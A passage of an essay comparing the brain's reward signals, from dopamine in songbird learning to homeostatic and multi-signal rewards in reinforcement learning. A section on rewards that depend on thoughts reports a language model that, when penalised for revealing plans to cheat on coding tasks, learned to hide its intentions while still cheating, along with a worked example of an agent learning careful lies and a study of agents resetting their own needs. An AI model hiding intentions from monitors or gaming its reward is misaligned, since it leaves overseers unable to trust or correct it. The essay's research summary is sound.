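Part of this result could be circular. If dopamine strengthens whatever it follows, a bird's adult song will resemble the renditions that came with dopamine, whether or not the bird is copying anyone. Copying is more likely, though, because when a bird was adding an element of his tutor's syllable to his own, renditions with that element came with more dopamine. In earlier experiments, stimulating dopamine release after high-pitched versions of a syllable led adult birds to raise its pitch, which also supports a causal role for dopamine. Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off*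 (2025) describes results that a Duke University team published on the same day. Skilful singing again came with a rise in dopamine, this time in young finches practising in individual soundproof rooms.

Nobody yet knows how a young songbird's brain compares a note he sings with his memory of the tutor's song. One possibility is that hearing areas learn to cancel the tutor's song, so the same circuit would both store the song and evaluate the bird's attempts to copy it. While the young bird listens, signals that mark each moment of the song would gradually come to offset the activity that the sound normally causes. When he later sings, these signals would cancel the activity caused by a right note, but a wrong note would leave some activity over as a measure of the error.

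Some of the standard is innate. In 2016 Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but spaced them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finch song.

Marblestone sees the bird's song evaluator as something like a thought assessor. The experiments support the broader idea that an innate tendency to copy can combine with a learned standard to produce a reward. They fit the thought assessor mechanism less closely, because a thought assessor learns by predicting an innate reaction, and nobody has identified which reaction the song evaluator would predict.

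### Singing to a female

An adult male songbird still practises when he is alone, but he sings to females to attract a mate. *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship* (Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues, 2023) compared dopamine signals in the two settings. In Area X, an error score calculated from the difference between the responses to clean and distorted syllables averaged 7.4 when the male sang alone and 3.4 when he sang to a female. The signal was much weaker during courtship but did not disappear in every bird.

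The female's calls took over part of its role. Dopamine in Area X rose clearly when she called during the male's song, with an average score of 4.5, compared with 1.9 when she called while he was silent. Recorded calls, knocks and bursts of noise during his song had no reliable effect. His brain was therefore responding to a live female calling during his song, not to unexpected sounds in general.

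Some of the birds were also thirsty, and had learned to peck a spout for water after a light came on. They pecked less often when singing, and least often when singing to a female. The dopamine response to the light also shrank. Keramati and Gutkin describe this kind of competition between needs, although their theory would have to include a set point for courtship to cover this case.

The signals also went to different places. Dopamine responses to water appeared both in Area X and in a neighbouring part of the striatum, but responses to singing errors were rare in the neighbouring part, where the average score was 0.8. A single error signal sent to the whole brain would not produce this pattern, so it is good evidence that brains can train different parts on different outcomes, as Byrnes argued in his reply to Silver and colleagues.

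Practising and performing need different rewards because they use variation differently. Suppose a male songbird's usual version of a syllable matches his tutor's with a score of 0.9, while his variations on it average 0.8 but occasionally reach 0.95. When he is alone, a worse attempt does him little harm, and he can repeat the better ones. In front of a female, the same variation makes his song worse on average when it matters most.

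*Neural dynamics underlying birdsong practice and performance* (Singh Alvarado, Goffinet et al., 2021) describes a male zebra finch's song as more varied when he is alone and more uniform when a female is present. *Social Context–Induced Song Variation Affects Female Behavior and Gene Expression* (Woolley and Doupe, 2008) links this variation to a forebrain circuit that is less active and less variable during courtship. Females prefer uniform song, according to *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches*.

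A signal that grades small differences between renditions provides less information when the renditions are nearly identical. The female's reaction is available only during courtship. One reward function could cover both situations if its inputs included whether a female was present, just as the delivery robot's reward needed to include the side it had taken earlier. *2. Performance*, the Gadagkar Lab's summary of its research, describes how the brain switches between the two as an open question.

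The separation is also incomplete, because calls from females seem to influence how young males learn their songs. And dopamine in the song system does more than signal how well the bird sang the last syllable. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, found brief rises in dopamine at the start of a song sequence. While a bird was still learning, these rises came later in the sequence, and they moved towards the start as the song matured. In adults, when they blocked the signal at the start, the song gradually deteriorated. The bird has not yet sung a right or wrong note at that point, so the signal can't be feedback on the last syllable. It could be a learned prediction that a good song is coming, like the monkeys' response to the light, or it could help the bird begin.

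## What would artificial rewards need to match the brain's?

Judging by the evidence from animals, an artificial reward would need six properties to match the brain's:

- It depends on the learner's internal state, as the reward for food depends on hunger.
- It includes several signals that train different parts of the learner.
- Built-in detectors give feedback before the learner has any concepts of its own.
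- Predictors that the learner acquires later feed back into the reward.
- The signals change as the learner develops.
- Some signals depend on what the learner is thinking as well as on what it does.

Researchers have built partial versions of all six, mostly in small simulations and only one or two at a time.

### Needs that change the reward

In one experiment, rats learned that one lever came with sugar solution and another with extremely salty water. Researchers then gave them drugs that mimic severe salt deprivation, a state the rats had never been in. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. A TD learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it rewarding.

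Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, explain this with a learner that has a separate value function Vᵢ for each kind of reward. It combines them using its current needs, mᵢ, as weights:

V(x) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(x)

Suppose each lever predicts one unit of its substance, and the weights are 1 for sugar and −1 for salt. The salt lever is then worth −1. If deprivation raises the weight on salt to 2, the salt lever is immediately worth 2, with no new experience.

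In tests on a 6 × 6 grid with three objects, only one of which was valuable at a time, the method adapted better than ordinary TD learning when the valuable object changed. It did about as well as the successor representation, a method that learns which squares tend to follow which, but stored 108 numbers instead of 1,296. The designer still has to list the kinds of reward in advance.

Other artificial learners respond to needs. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts its learning when its battery is low or time is short. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) cites an experiment in which a simple reward for capturing food did not teach a learner to regulate its internal state.

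A learner rewarded for meeting needs may find a way to remove a need without doing anything useful. Tampering with one's own reward signal like this is called wireheading. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) studied it in a small grid world where agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents earned rewards for the task and for satisfying three growing needs: to see new views, pick things up and open doors. In some runs, a spare action reset all three needs to zero.

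Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Yet the reward favoured solving the task. As in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, the rewards for reducing needs largely cancel, so they can never add up to more than 0.75 in an episode. Metoyer later checked 200 layouts and found that each had a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75. The best routes used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal.

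The agents never found such a policy, and their behaviour stayed close to random. A penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored success in every run, while a penalty of 0.01 left it at 3 runs in 20. An animal usually has to work for its food, and a designer may have to add a penalty that serves a similar purpose.

### Separate signals for separate parts

Engineers already train single systems on more than one signal. *Hierarchical motor control in mammals and machines*, a 2019 review, describes controllers that learn a task from its reward while other parts of the network learn to predict what the sensors will detect, which can reduce the amount of experience the controllers need. Giving different parts of the network different rewards is a further step.

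Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, simulated an animal that had to keep four internal quantities at 5 as they steadily ran down. The resource that replenished each quantity was in a different corner of a grid. One version of the animal had a single network, trained on a reward that combined all four needs. The other had four smaller networks, each trained on a reward for one need, and chose the action with the highest total value across the four. Each version had 1.09 million weights and 30,000 steps to learn.

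The single network needed a long initial period of random exploration to do well, while the version with four networks did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one need controls behavior, it takes the agent to places the other networks would not have selected, so those networks explore as a side effect. They also reported in *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) that learners of this kind performed well as the number of needs grew.

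Halfway through training, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one quantity at 20. The four networks kept the other three quantities steady, but the single network did not recover. The experiment used Keramati and Gutkin's reward formula, which may explain much of this difference because one large gap shrinks the reward for closing the others. With one gap stuck at 15, the single network earns √(15⁴ + 1⁴) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002 for closing a gap of 1 elsewhere, while a network with its own reward earns 1 for the same change. A fairer test would give the single network the sum of the four separate rewards.

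A little evidence suggests that mammals also divide their learning signals by kind of reward. Millidge and colleagues reanalysed recordings of 19 dopamine neurons in one monkey as it expected either juice or banana. Seven of the neurons responded to the kind of reward as well as to how much the monkey liked it. Most neurons carried a mixture of the two signals, so the brain probably doesn't have a separate set of dopamine neurons for each need.

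### Detectors that start learning off

A built-in detector can guide a learner that doesn't yet understand anything, as the motion detector did in Ullman's model of hands and gaze. Marblestone's essay in Asterisk describes a possible next step, in which an infant who can follow a caretaker's gaze can attend to the same things as the caretaker, which helps the infant learn by imitation.

Detectors in artificial learners usually suit only one task. Metoyer's agents had detectors for picking up objects and opening doors, which make up most of the task. Once Metoyer controlled for the hand-written rewards for these events, the needs did not improve exploration. *Brain-SAD* (2026) describes FNI-RL, a driving system by Yang and colleagues that imitates fear reactions in the amygdala. One learner drives for reward while keeping its total fear below a limit, and an adversary tries to raise that fear.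 Researchers still lack a small set of detectors that helps with many tasks, the way a face detector helps a baby.

### Learned predictors in the reward

A detector that responds only to visible spiders would let a frightened person feel better by closing their eyes. *Reward Function Design* uses this example to argue that learned predictions have to affect the reward itself, as Byrnes's thought assessors would. If the predictions affect only the value function, the learner will come to treat unseen spiders as harmless with further experience.

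In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) built a reward that depends on a learned predictor. Their simulation copies an experiment in which one capuchin monkey had food and could share it with another through a mesh. At each step, the agent with the food either ate or passed food to its partner. Each agent's energy could drop from high to low at random, and the episode ended if either agent stayed low for ten steps.

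An agent that cared only about its own energy rarely passed any food. Letting it see its partner's energy made almost no difference. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's drive to its own:

D = D(self) + 0.5 × D(partner)

Both agents then stayed alive much longer. If the agent could also see the partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it.

In a further version, the agent couldn't observe its partner's energy directly, only an "expression" made up of five numbers that depended on that energy. Both agents produced expressions in the same way, so the agent could learn to read them by practising on its own expressions. Sharing developed as it got better at this. But the designers chose the weight of 0.5, and the agent could change its partner's expression only by feeding it. A more capable learner might find an easier way to change the expression.

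*Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) also uses a reward that depends on what the learner has learned. It trains a simulated zebrafish on a drive calculated from the fish's own model of the world, without any external reward. The paper reports that the simulation predicts the behaviour and brain activity of real zebrafish.

### A schedule for development

*CURIOUS* (2018) describes a learner that practises several kinds of goal and concentrates on those where its success rate is changing fastest, up or down. It therefore spends less time on impossible goals and returns to skills it is forgetting. Its learning goes through distinct phases without a preset schedule.

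A brain's schedule also depends on age. A young zebra finch, for example, memorizes a song before he can sing it. Zheng and colleagues searched for rewards for artificial learners and found ones that encouraged exploration early in a lifetime and discouraged it later. Marblestone thinks brains train different parts of their networks on different rewards at different ages, but neither approach tests whether doing so helps.

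### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what a learner visibly does and what happens in the world. He argues that almost all published rewards are behaviorist, and that they can't distinguish honesty from undetected lying.

Suppose a lie earns an agent 2 points, and its supervisors deduct 10 if they catch it. They catch 90% of clumsy lies but only 5% of careful ones. A clumsy lie then earns 2 − 9 = −7 points on average and a careful lie earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the agent learns to lie carefully.

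People often behave well even when nobody would find out if they didn't. Byrnes imagines an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it destroy a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know. He thinks that human social rewards respond to thoughts as well as events. Someone who imagines how their friends would react to their actions can feel pride immediately, even when alone.

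The best-known artificial reward that isn't behaviorist is curiosity, which depends on what the learner can already predict. A reward for honesty would be much harder to build. It would have to detect intentions to deceive from the network's internal state, and training would favour any deceptive intentions it missed.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI saw a version of this problem when they penalized a language model for written reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. With enough training, the model learned to hide its intentions in its reasoning and still cheated often. A measure of the network's internal activity might be harder to evade, but training would also push the model to evade it.

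### Do rich rewards improve ability or values?

Adam Marblestone suspects that the brain's training signals are a large part of why people learn so much from so little experience. In a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that AI researchers tend to prefer mathematically simple signals, while evolution may have built many specific ones that together act as a curriculum. He called this a hunch. The brain might also have a better learning rule, or a visual system with useful built-in assumptions about objects, and he said these explanations were hard to separate.

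Byrnes developed the theory that Marblestone draws on, but he disagrees that reward functions explain why people can do things language models can't, such as founding and running an innovative company. He thinks a quite simple reward would be enough for an AI far more capable than any person, though such an AI would probably be ruthless. He studies the brain's rewards because they may explain why people are often compassionate and follow norms.

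Both could be right if rich rewards make learning faster without raising the level a learner can eventually reach. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess with a simple reward, but it played 44 million training games. At ten games a day, a person would need about 150 lifetimes to play that many.

The small experiments give mixed evidence about speed. Dulberg's learner reached stable levels sooner with four rewards, but in Metoyer's experiment, adding needs didn't improve exploration beyond what rewards for particular events achieved. Yoshida and Man's result bears more directly on values. Their agent could have learned to feed its partner once it could see the partner's hunger, but it wasn't rewarded for doing so until that hunger affected its own reward.

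### Learning to drive

Byrnes points out that a person can learn to drive with about 30 hours of practice, while teaching a computer to drive took dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. Comparing hours of experience is more informative, because the $5 billion also paid for things like sensors and safety tests.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) trained a driving policy from scratch in a simulator, using a reward with a few hand-written terms, such as reaching a destination and avoiding collisions. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training. At 40 kilometres an hour, that would take 40 million hours, over a million times the 30 hours a person takes to learn.

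| Possible reason for the gap | What the evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| Experience before the first lesson | By 17, a person has been awake for roughly 90,000 hours. Counting all of them reduces the ratio from over a million to about 400. |
| Standard reached | The simulated policy averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents in simulation, so much of its training went beyond what a new driver achieves. |
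| Roads built for people | This makes driving easier for people, but self-driving cars use the same roads. |
| Inherited vision and a better learning rule | These probably help people, but nobody has measured how much. |
| Richer rewards | No experiment has isolated their effect on driving. |

These figures are rough, since teenagers learn nothing about driving in most of their waking hours. The simulator also gave the policy the positions of the lanes and other cars, so the policy never had to learn to see. Still, earlier experience is the largest factor that anyone can quantify.

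The environment also affects what a learner can acquire. People have spent over a century adapting cars, signs and rules to human eyes and habits. Even with a better reward function, a blind person couldn't realistically learn to drive safely on today's roads, and someone who knows neither English nor Welsh couldn't pass the British theory test.

Reinforcement learners can learn quickly from a simple reward. In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall and colleagues rewarded a real car for the distance it travelled before its safety driver took over. The car learned to follow a lane on a short stretch of road in under an hour of driving, and learned faster when a second network first compressed its camera images. Following an empty lane is a small part of driving, but the comparison shows that a better representation can speed up learning under the same reward.

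The effects of earlier experience are hard to separate from those of rewards. A child who chases a ball or rides a bicycle for fun learns to judge speed and distance, and innate rewards for play and exploration lead the child to practise. If those rewards produce more useful experience, they are partly responsible for how quickly the child later learns to drive. Evidence that people learn to drive quickly because of what they already know is therefore compatible with Marblestone's hunch.

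### One reward and many subproblems

The main alternative to a richer reward is to let the agent set its own intermediate goals. Sutton proposed this in 2025 as the OaK architecture, short for options and knowledge. An option is a learned way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. The agent has one fixed reward and continually repeats five steps:

1. It constructs features from its experience, such as being in the left lane.
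2. It sets itself the subproblem of reaching a state with that feature.
3. It learns an option that solves the subproblem.
4. It learns to predict where the option leads and how much reward it earns on the way.
5. It uses these predictions to plan.

The subproblems still include the main reward. Suppose the main reward is −1 for changing lanes safely, because of lost time, and averages −20 for cutting in, because of collisions. If the subproblem adds a bonus of 5 for reaching the left lane, changing safely scores 4 and cutting in scores −15. Without the main reward, both would score 5.

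In OaK, the agent has to discover the kind of intermediate goals that Marblestone thinks evolution supplies. This makes the design more general, but the agent has to learn things that some animals know innately. A young animal with an innate fear of looming objects doesn't need to be hit by one to learn that they matter. Sutton acknowledges that OaK depends on networks that can reliably keep learning and construct useful new features, and both remain open problems. OaK also doesn't specify what the main reward should be. If that reward is wrong, the intermediate goals will help the agent pursue the wrong thing more effectively.

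### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would give identical learners the same number of steps and the same computing budget, and vary only the reward or how the learner uses it:

| Group | Reward | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Success at the task | Baseline |
| Rich | Success, plus built-in needs and detectors | Tests Marblestone's hunch |
| Scrambled | Success, plus equally large and frequent rewards for irrelevant events | Shows whether any extra feedback would help |
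| OaK | Success, with subproblems the learner invents | Tests whether the learner can replace the built-in signals |

The learners would have different experiences, because a reward changes what a learner looks for. Rich rewards may help in this way, so the experiment should allow these differences. The people who write the rich reward should not know the test tasks in advance, or they could reward the steps towards solving them. Any computation they use to find that reward should count towards the budget of the learner trained with it.

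The researchers would need to repeat the comparison with increasing amounts of training. If learners with the rich reward lead early but those with the simple reward catch up, the rich reward helps learners learn faster but doesn't raise their final ability. A lead that persists even with the most training tested would count against Byrnes's view of ability.

To test values, the researchers could put the trained learners in situations unlike those in training, where they could gain by harming another agent with no chance of being caught. The rich reward would have to include social signals like Yoshida and Man's. If learners with the rich reward were just as capable but did less harm, that would support Byrnes's claim about what rich rewards are for.
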